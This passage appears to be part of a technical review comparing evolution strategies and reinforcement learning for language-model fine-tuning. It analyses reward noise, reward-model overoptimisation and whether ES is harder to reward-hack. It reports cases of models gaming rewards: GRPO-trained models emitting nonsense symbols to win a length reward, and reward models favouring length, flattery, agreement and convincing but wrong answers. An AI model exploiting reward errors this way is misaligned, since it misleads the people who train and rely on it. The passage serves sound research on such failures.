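Averaging over more prompts is the obvious remedy for random error. If one response's score has error variance v, a batch of B prompts gives τ² = v/B. The number of candidates needed is then proportional to 1 + v/(Bσ²|g|²), and the number of responses to

B + v/(σ²|g|²)

The second term doesn't depend on B, so with a fixed budget of responses, it is better to test more candidates on fewer prompts than to measure each candidate precisely. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.02, the second term is about 640. Cutting the batch from 200 prompts to 20 therefore saves around a fifth of the responses, and cutting it further saves very little.

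Hardware is normally more efficient when many responses share a perturbation. EGGROLL largely removes this obstacle, so Sarkar and colleagues can give every response its own perturbation. This makes their design suitable for noisy scores, although they built it for speed.

The choice of prompts also adds noise. Scoring two candidates on the same prompts cancels the effect of general difficulty, so only the questions that one candidate solves and the other fails affect the comparison. Cho and Han measured the correlation between two mirrored candidates in which school mathematics problems they got right. It was about 0.37, 0.45 and 0.62 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Sharing prompts reduces the variance of the comparison by a fraction equal to this correlation, so it helped the largest model most.

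Qiu and colleagues used greedy decoding (always picking the most likely token), so rerunning a candidate on the same prompts produces the same answers, and a fixed checker gives them the same score.

Re-evaluation can therefore help only where something in the loop is still random, such as a human annotator or an AI judge that samples its verdict. Scoring every response k times divides the scorer's error variance by k, but the number of judgements needed for the same update quality becomes proportional to k + ρ. One judgement per response is therefore the most efficient choice when judging uses most of the resources. Repeated judgements are worthwhile when generating a response takes far more resources than scoring it.

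Scoring a few candidates more than once is still useful for checking how much the noise matters. Nikolaus Hansen and colleagues built this check into CMA-ES, a form of ES that also learns which directions to perturb more. Their method scores some candidates twice and measures how much the rankings change. If the rankings change a lot, it increases the evaluation effort or enlarges the perturbations.

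If the reward stays linear, larger perturbations reduce ρ in proportion to 1/σ², so quadrupling σ cuts it sixteenfold. In language models the reward evidently doesn't stay linear for long, given that Kaya and Hashemi lost a lot of reward when they raised σ from 0.001 to 0.004.

Noise also changes the case for LOO-ROLL, Kaya and Hashemi's variant that tests each perturbation once instead of in a mirrored pair. At an equal number of evaluations, its squared error relative to mirrored pairs is about

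(1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ)

Without noise, this ratio is one half, as they found. It rises to two thirds at ρ = 1 and 0.92 at ρ = 10, because a mirrored pair also averages two independent scoring errors. The two designs are nearly equivalent when the scorer is very noisy.

### When normalisation amplifies noise

Because z-scores always have the same spread, pure noise moves the weights as far as an informative reward does. With the settings of Hoy and colleagues, that is a distance of about 8.7 per iteration in no useful direction. With raw scores, the step shrinks as the differences between candidates shrink, down to the size that scoring error alone produces.

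Random error in the reward matters most near the end of training or on a task that the model can barely do. In both cases the true differences between candidates are small, and z-scoring magnifies the errors.

Ranks have the same weakness, since a random ordering has the same spread as a meaningful one, but they do protect against rare, large errors. Suppose 29 candidates score around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the thirtieth scores 0 because its evaluation crashed. The crashed candidate gets a z-score of about −5.3, and the z-scores of the other 29 have a standard deviation of only about 0.22. With ranks, those 29 candidates keep nearly all their influence. When scores are bell-shaped, ranks retain about 98% of the progress per step. However, binary rewards with few prompts produce many ties, and breaking ties at random adds noise.

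Cho and Han studied ties and normalisation together. They scored candidates in mirrored pairs and called the difference between the two scores the advantage. With a right-or-wrong reward on B questions, the two scores are often exactly equal, and the pair then gives no direction. If the model's accuracy is p and the two candidates' answers have correlation c, the probability of this is approximately

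q ≈ 1 / √(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − c))

For the 1.5-billion-weight model on 16 problems, p was 0.466 and c was 0.424, which gives q = 0.186. The measured rate over 200 pairs was 0.190. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, the average error was 0.020.

All N pairs tie with probability qᴺ. In this example, two pairs both tie 3.6% of the time. In every combination, five pairs were enough to make a completely uninformative step less than 5% likely, so ties alone can't explain why small populations fail.

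Cho and Han attribute the problem to z-scoring, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. With two pairs, this always gives +1 and −1, whether the advantages differ by one question or by ten. The update can therefore move away from a perturbation that improved the model. If the advantages are 0.2 and 0.1, both perturbations helped, but the update moves towards the first and away from the second.

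They then trained the three Qwen models with two pairs per step, on school mathematics and on TREC, a question-classification task. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. With raw advantages, it improved in five cases and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on mathematics.

The difference between the two conditions may be due to step size. Both used the same learning rate, but the formula above implies a typical raw advantage of about 0.13 for the 1.5-billion-weight model, so raw steps were around seven times shorter than normalised ones. A lower learning rate might have rescued the z-scored runs too, but Cho and Han did not test that. They also did not test their proposed remedy, which is to stop the divisor in the z-score from falling below a fixed floor.

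Their rewards were also free of label noise. With noisy labels, the probability of a tie would be a poor guide to how informative the pairs are. Independent flips with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 would lower q in the example from 0.19 to 0.16, because random errors break ties, even though the pairs would provide less information. An experimenter would need about 2.7 times as many problems to compare the two candidates as precisely as with a perfect checker.

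### GRPO with a noisy verifier

None of the studies discussed here directly compares ES and GRPO training with deliberately corrupted rewards. The nearest evidence covers only RL. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs and randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts. They sampled eight responses per prompt, used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

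| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | 1 − a − b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

GRPO's threshold matches the one given by the formula for ES. GRPO learns when a + b is below 1, makes no progress at 1, and causes the model to collapse above 1. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that, without a KL penalty, noise changes only the speed of learning and not the end result. Their runs are consistent with this but, as they acknowledge, too short to establish it.

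False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same value of 1 − a − b, possibly because there were more wrong answers to misjudge. When 87% of answers are wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers adds nearly seven times as much variance as one that rejects 70% of correct answers. The same arithmetic applies to ES. It also implies that false negatives should do more damage once a model is right more than half the time, but these runs never reached that accuracy.

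Other RL results vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, though part of that may reflect the absence of GRPO's usual clipping. The noise rate alone doesn't determine how much RL performance drops, and there is little reason to expect that it would for ES.

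The missing comparison between ES and GRPO would be easy to run on Countdown by flipping the verifier's verdicts at known rates and giving both methods the same number of scored responses. Batch averaging alone is no reason to expect ES to do better, because ES averages each candidate's score over a whole batch before using it, and GRPO also averages its gradient over many responses.

### Errors that repeat

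The results so far assume that error rates are the same for all candidates. Cai and colleagues also trained GRPO with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers, but rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The two rates summed to less than 1 for every format, yet training lowered average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Runs with their two corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

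With the same checker, ES would favor a less accurate candidate. A candidate that is right half the time and always uses a safe format has an expected score of 0.575, compared with 0.55 for one that is always right but uses a risky format. Using more prompts would only make ES select the less accurate candidate more reliably.

Cai and colleagues also computed each flip from the text of the response, so the checker would return the same verdict every time it checked the same response. Real checkers can show a similar pattern. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

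A reward model normally behaves this way too. It is a fixed network, so it gives the same prompt and response the same score every time, with the same error. The error cancels when two candidates write the same response but persists when they write different ones. Repeated scores of one response would have a standard deviation of zero even if they were all wrong.

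## How do reward models fail when they are optimised against?

A reward model repeats its errors, so training can lead a policy to responses that the reward model overrates, and the policy can then keep producing them. Measuring the harm requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of responses, and human ratings on that scale are usually too expensive.

### The gold-model experiment

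In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90% of these comparisons.

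They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

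Under both methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward over the starting model:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for RL

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The RL formula can't hold very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

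The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of 1.0. Reaching it takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4. If α = 1 and β = 0.4 for RL, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8, and the gain doesn't fall back to zero until d ≈ 12.

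Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined less, while α for RL barely changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

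A gold model can't reveal mistakes that human raters would make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. Real training against human preferences is affected by these mistakes as well as the problem that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Why KL is a poor yardstick for ES

RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A change in behaviour unrelated to the reward adds KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can raise reward and add little KL.

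Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found a similar difference between methods. For a summarisation task and a safety task, they calculated the highest reward any policy could reach at each level of KL. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search over settings.

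Measuring KL could make overoptimisation under evolution strategies (ES) appear to start earlier or later than it really does. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, training on Countdown changed the model's outputs on that task less under ES than under GRPO, at similar accuracy. If KL were measured on Countdown prompts, overoptimisation under ES would therefore appear to start too early. But later training on mathematics changed the outputs on chemistry questions far more under ES than under GRPO. If KL were measured on a broad set of prompts, this drift would stretch the ES curve to the right and make overoptimisation appear to start too late.

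Plotting gold reward against proxy reward gives a fairer comparison, because the proxy reward is what each method optimises. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and RL were much more alike on that scale. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent error, both with normal distributions. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected gain in gold reward is

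proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, but more slowly than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

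The KL penalty limits how much such an error can distort the policy. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at first, but the proxy overrates one by 0.5. At λ = 1, the policy produces the overrated response 1.6 times as often as the other. At λ = 0.1 the ratio is 148, and at λ = 0.05 it is about 22,000.

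Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the resulting loss of gold reward, compared with a policy optimised on the gold reward itself. As λ falls, the relative weight of an overrated response grows exponentially. They describe this as exponential growth in the impact of proxy error, but the loss itself can't exceed the range of the gold reward, and an error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels. The basic ES loop has no such penalty, so how far it can exploit an error is limited mainly by the length of the run and the size of its steps.

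### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods train the language model on recorded comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights and seven strengths of KL constraint. As a stand-in for gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

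Quality rose and then fell under all three methods. Runs with loose constraints peaked after only a quarter of the data. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore support the general shape of the curve but don't favour either formula.

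The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. Direct preference methods use the language model as its own implicit reward model, so a smaller language model also means a weaker reward model. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the language model hardly matters.

These methods never query a scorer on new responses during training. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even without an active search for high scores.

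### How much more preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. They modelled the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and proved that

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8s to 5.2s, a 37% gain from 500 times as many labels.

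They tested this with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones, though the fit was slightly looser.

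The theory suggests a KL budget that grows with log(pM). For the 66,000 pairs behind DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, the logarithm in the bound is about 12 nats if p = 1 and 7 nats if p = 0.01. These figures are rough guides at best, because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged language model. ES and RL change the model, so they can reach responses that it would almost never have produced before, and the proxy may have no relevant data for those responses.

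### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no guarantee against heavy-tailed reward error, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the original model. A new policy behaves normally except that, with probability 10/t, it writes a response whose error exceeds t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, however large t is. The table compares the new policy's KL divergence from the original model in this case with the divergence when the error has a light tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

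| t | How often the policy exploits the error | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero as the policy exploits larger and rarer errors. In the second row, the policy behaves like the original model 99.99% of the time, so its average quality barely changes even though its proxy reward is much higher. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty does keep raising the gold reward, provided that gold reward has no upper limit.

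Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked light-tailed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings, but using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and add only 0.026 to the average reward. These results are reassuring about the two models, though they concern total scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues also accept that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

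A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post presenting the result, objected that training would have to sample the extreme rewards to learn from them, so the outliers should be easy to spot. The reply conceded that a policy earning such rewards would be difficult but not impossible to detect, and suggested that future training methods might use rewards people can't inspect. The objection applies well to today's ES, because each update uses only scores that the experimenter can log.

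*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats in both rows, so making the exploit rarer no longer reduces the divergence. The paper's guarantees cover tails heavier than exponential but lighter than the one in this example.

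*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in best-of-n, assuming that gold reward is bounded and error is independent of it. With normally distributed error, more samples always help. With Laplace error, whose tails are exponential, gold reward levels off, and with heavier tails it eventually returns to the original model's average. If the error is instead largest for bad responses, even normally distributed error can make best-of-n worse than random selection. In one simulated failure of this kind, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 83%.

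Squashing the scores into a fixed range prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, because no single response can then score high enough to cause it. It doesn't help best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. ES averages scores over a batch before comparing candidates, so squashing each response's score first can change which candidate wins. An unsquashed score of 1,000 on one prompt out of 20 adds 50 to a candidate's fitness, and ranking the candidates afterwards doesn't remove that advantage.

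Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in public data covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, and occurred only in code generation. However, the data had only 32 responses per prompt, and n samples mostly test the top 1/n of the score distribution, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors confined to the top 1%.

### Recurring weaknesses

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the errors that training tends to exploit. Much of its evidence is qualitative, so it is clearer that these errors recur than how often they do.

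Raters often mistake long answers for thorough ones, and reward models pick up this preference. Wang and colleagues cite work attributing a large portion of the gains from standard preference training to length. They also describe reward models for step-by-step reasoning that score longer steps higher even when the logic is the same. Rafailov and colleagues still saw overoptimisation after adding a length penalty to DPO, so correcting for length doesn't solve the whole problem. In their experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models.

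An authoritative tone or elaborate formatting can raise a response's score without improving its content. AI judges have similar biases, and a model trained against one can learn to exploit them. DeepSeek randomises the order of the answers to counter position bias, but this doesn't remove style bias, because an answer's style is the same in any position.

People tend to prefer answers that confirm their views, so reward models trained on their choices can reward agreement over accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of twelve language models in which the larger ones tended to agree with users more. They suggest larger models are better at inferring what a user believes. The evaluation tested the language models rather than their reward models, so it doesn't show how much of this tendency came from the reward.

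*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make incorrect answers more convincing to raters. If the rater and the reward model make the same mistake, comparing their judgements won't reveal it.

Optimising against a reward model may do more harm when its inputs are in an unfamiliar format. Gui and colleagues used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically significant decline in accuracy as the number of samples grew. But when one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four samples and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. Masking the question while keeping the usual layout reduced the fall to 0.8 points, within the margin of error. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to have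 done more harm than the missing information.

A larger AI judge may help, but better performance on a benchmark doesn't guarantee better training. Wang and colleagues report that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict outperformed answer-only judges on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when the judges supplied the reward for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges were associated with higher gold ratings across 16 configurations. However, the same learned evaluator chose the checkpoints and rated them, and the analysis doesn't estimate variation between random seeds.

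Benchmarks usually average over all kinds of responses, but strong optimisation concentrates on those with the highest scores. At n = 64, best-of-n selects a response from the top 1% of the distribution about half the time. On real reward models, however, Gui and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy and their measure of errors among the top scores were about equally good at predicting where limiting n would help.

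### What depends on the optimiser

Changing the reward model can be enough to stop reward hacking, because the errors are in the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training against an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty led to reward hacking. Once further training had made the reward model more pessimistic, the unpenalised policy performed better than the penalised one.

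The optimiser determines which of the reward model's errors training reaches, and how soon. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that this can affect gold reward even when proxy reward is equal. The experiment periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. In theory, k stages of this kind should have the same optimum as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. The proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The paper attributes the difference to the path training took, so ES could in principle exploit fewer or more errors than RL at the same proxy reward.

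A reward model's bias towards longer answers is probably easy for any of these methods to exploit, because small changes in wordiness affect many answers at once. Best-of-n is much less likely to find an exploit that depends on an unusual response. If the original model writes that response once in a million attempts, best-of-n with 1,000 samples has about a 0.1% chance of finding it on a given prompt. RL and ES can both make such a response more common as they change the model, but they may find different exploits in the same reward model because RL explores by sampling tokens and ES by perturbing weights.

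## Are evolution strategies harder to reward-hack than reinforcement learning?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning (RL). Their evidence is a single experiment in which they trained a language model to give shorter answers.

### The conciseness experiment

The experiment trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on only two prompts. The reward was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the response and a short reference answer. One prompt asked for 3 + 5, with the reference "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference "No". The premises imply "Yes", which loses a point because it is one character longer than "No".

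Qiu and colleagues ran ES and GRPO for 1,000 iterations with four random seeds, generating 30 responses per prompt in each iteration. They tested GRPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with eleven KL penalty strengths from 0 to 1, and ES at three perturbation scales with no KL penalty. They then sampled 20 responses to each of eight new prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?". They rescaled the reward to be 1 for a perfect match in length and 0 for a miss of 2,000 characters, and reported only settings with an average rescaled reward above 0.85.

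| Method | Setting | Reward | Average miss in characters | KL from the original model | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | penalty 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO | penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO | penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
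| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. ES did not, although nothing in its reward discouraged them. ES results also varied far less between runs.

In further runs at lower learning rates (2 or 3 × 10⁻⁶), GRPO hardly changed the length of the answers at any penalty. It reached high rewards only with a higher learning rate and a weak penalty, and those settings also produced the nonsense. A GRPO user would have to search for a fairly narrow range of settings that allow progress without hacking, while ES worked without that search.

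The figures in the table are unchanged in the paper's February 2026 revision. Qiu and colleagues also listed "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES on their poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and repeated the claim in their slides without new data. No independent replication or refutation seems to have appeared yet.

### What the experiment leaves open

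Both ES settings in the table have a higher average reward than either GRPO setting that hacked, so these results don't support the explanation that ES avoided hacking because it optimised less.

But according to the table's caption, the results include only models that did not hack. A hacked model that writes two or three symbols scores almost 1, so leaving such models out lowers GRPO's average. For example, if one of the four unpenalised runs hacked and scored 1, and the other three averaged 0.867, the full average would be 0.90. The table therefore compares ES only with the GRPO runs that did not hack, and ES may never have reached the reward at which the others hacked.

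The number of runs is also small. None of the eight ES runs, four at each setting in the table, showed hacking, but the true hacking rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many GRPO runs showed hacking. The difference from ES would be statistically significant only if at least five of the eight GRPO runs with a penalty of 0 or 0.01 did.

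The KL figures are less informative than they look. At nearly equal reward, ES with σ = 0.0015 had about half the KL of GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167, but with four runs each, the gap of 0.78 is less than two standard errors. KL also doesn't track hacking in this table. Unpenalised GRPO hacked and averaged a KL of 0.861, while the penalised settings that didn't hack averaged 1.384 and 1.591. Excluding hacked models may partly explain this.

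Lower KL could mean that ES found a more economical way to shorten answers. It could also mean that ES simply hadn't changed the model's behaviour enough for nonsense to appear. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep training ES until its KL reached about 1.5 and see what it wrote. (Distance in weights wouldn't settle the matter, because ES usually moves the weights much further than GRPO, as Hoy and colleagues found.)

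The biggest limitation is the reward, which gives an honest one-word answer and a nonsense string of the same length the same score, so hacking has no advantage over a good solution. The reference answers to the test prompts are one to five characters long, so even an empty response loses at most 0.0025 on the rescaled reward. The experiment tests which of several equally rewarded solutions each method ends up with. The conciseness rule contains no exploit that scores higher than every honest answer, which is the usual worry with a learned reward model.

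### Why a neighbourhood of weights may be harder to hack

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises a neighbourhood of weights, while RL optimises a single model. If an exploit works only at one setting of the weights, most of the neighbourhood gets no extra reward from it, so ES is pushed only weakly towards it.

The mathematics of Gaussian blurring makes this precise. Suppose an exploit adds a bump of height h to the reward, and along one direction in weight space the bump has the shape

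h · exp(−x² / (2w²))

where x is the distance from its centre and w is its width. Blurring with noise of scale σ lowers the height at the centre to

h · w / √(w² + σ²)

If the bump has width w in each of r independent directions, the reduction applies once per direction, so the surviving fraction is (w / √(w² + σ²))ʳ.

| Width of the bump | 1 direction | 10 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
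| w = σ/2 | 45% | 0.03% | about 0 |
| w = σ | 71% | 3% | about 0 |
| w = 3σ | 95% | 59% | 0.5% |
| w = 10σ | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Blurring has little effect on a bump that is narrow in one direction but a large effect on one that is narrow in many. Take an exploit with w = σ and an honest solution with w = 10σ, both over ten directions. ES would favor the exploit only if its reward were about 30 times as high. A verifier with rewards from 0 to 1 can give the exploit at most 1, so ES would favor the honest solution even if it were right only 4% of the time.

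This argument is strong, and it doesn't require knowing what the exploit looks like. It also suggests that a KL penalty might be unnecessary, because smoothing would filter out fragile exploits wherever the search went. The protection is weaker if the reward is unbounded, because a reward model with very large errors might well overestimate an exploit's reward by a factor of 30.

### Exploits that survive the blur

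Gaussian blurring does not change the slope of a linear reward. Suppose moving the weights in some direction makes answers steadily longer, and the reward rises steadily with length. Perturbations that lengthen answers and perturbations that shorten them then have opposite effects on the reward, which cancel in the average. ES therefore exploits the length bias as fast as it would without the blurring. The same may be true of biases toward flattery and heavy formatting.

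The usual perturbation scale is also small compared with the width of a model's ordinary skills. Kaya and Hashemi found that raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced reward by 70% in the mildest case. If blurring alone caused that loss, the bump formula with many gently curved directions implies that about 92% of the reward survives at σ = 0.001. An exploit as robust as the model's arithmetic would survive equally well, so the smoothing argument can explain the conciseness result only if the nonsense answers are much more fragile than normal behaviour.

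Exploits may be fragile at first, but training can make them more robust. Suppose a model writes a nonsense symbol because the symbol's logit (the score the network converts into a probability) exceeds that of the next-best token by a margin m. If random perturbations change this margin with a standard deviation of s, about 16% of candidates lose the exploit when m = s, but only about 0.1% do when m = 3s. Candidates that keep the exploit earn more reward, so ES increases the margin, which makes the exploit harder to disrupt. Averaging rewards over perturbations can stop ES from reaching a narrow exploit, but it gives no protection once the search has reached a wide enough part of it.

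A reward error that affects very few responses can still cover a broad region of weight space, which is the space that ES blurs. For example, a reward model may overrate one very specific sentence, and changing a single word may remove the advantage. A language model can still produce that sentence reliably over a wide range of weights, just as it can reliably recite a famous line.

To measure how fragile real exploits are, an experimenter could add noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO models that wrote nonsense and count how many of the noisy copies still wrote it. If nearly all did, averaging over the neighbourhood would not explain why ES avoided the exploit. None of the studies discussed here reports this test.

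### Robustness to perturbed weights

The idea that ES favours sturdy solutions comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues' *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). The genetic algorithm mutates whole networks and keeps the best, and its mutations were about a ninth as large as ES's perturbations. TRPO is an RL method that follows gradients without perturbing the weights. From each method, they chose networks that scored about 6,000, the usual threshold for a competent gait.

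For each network, they made 1,000 copies with random noise added to the weights and ran each copy 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the score of the original. Across ten networks per method, ES networks were significantly more robust than those from TRPO or the genetic algorithm when the noise had σ = 0.02. This supports the premise of the smoothing argument in a real task, though the test used the same noise ES had trained with. TRPO networks were also more robust than those from the genetic algorithm, even though TRPO adds no noise to the weights, so a method can find fairly robust solutions without averaging over nearby weights.

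Lehman and colleagues also ran ES on artificial reward functions of two variables. In one, the reward rises along a path that steadily narrows. ES with σ = 0.12 stops partway because most of its perturbed copies would fall off the path, while an ordinary gradient method continues to the end. ES therefore misses the better solutions further along the path, just as it would miss a narrow exploit, because averaging reward over perturbed copies disfavours narrow solutions whether or not they are exploits.

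Another function has a ring of high reward around a hole where the reward is zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settles in the middle of the hole because most of the perturbed copies land on the ring, which makes the average reward high. The unperturbed model at the centre gets zero reward. Users normally deploy the unperturbed model, so a high average across the perturbed copies doesn't guarantee that the deployed model will score well.

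With a small σ, ES behaved like the gradient method in all of these examples. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, at any σ, ES approaches a finite-difference estimate as the population grows. A finite-difference estimate finds a slope by comparing R(θ + σε) with R(θ). The two estimates differ only by R(θ) times the average perturbation, which shrinks towards zero in a large population. Both therefore approach the slope of the same blurred reward, and ES still needs a small σ to remove the blur and behave like the gradient method.

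Qiu and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise could make ES models harder to attack or to damage with later training. But Lehman and colleagues left open whether robust weights also help a network cope with noise in its environment, and the Atari results below give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Do flatter solutions hack less?

A flat solution is one whose reward changes little when the weights change a little. Expanding the blurred reward for small σ shows how ES prefers such solutions:

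J_σ(θ) ≈ R(θ) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the curvatures of R at θ)

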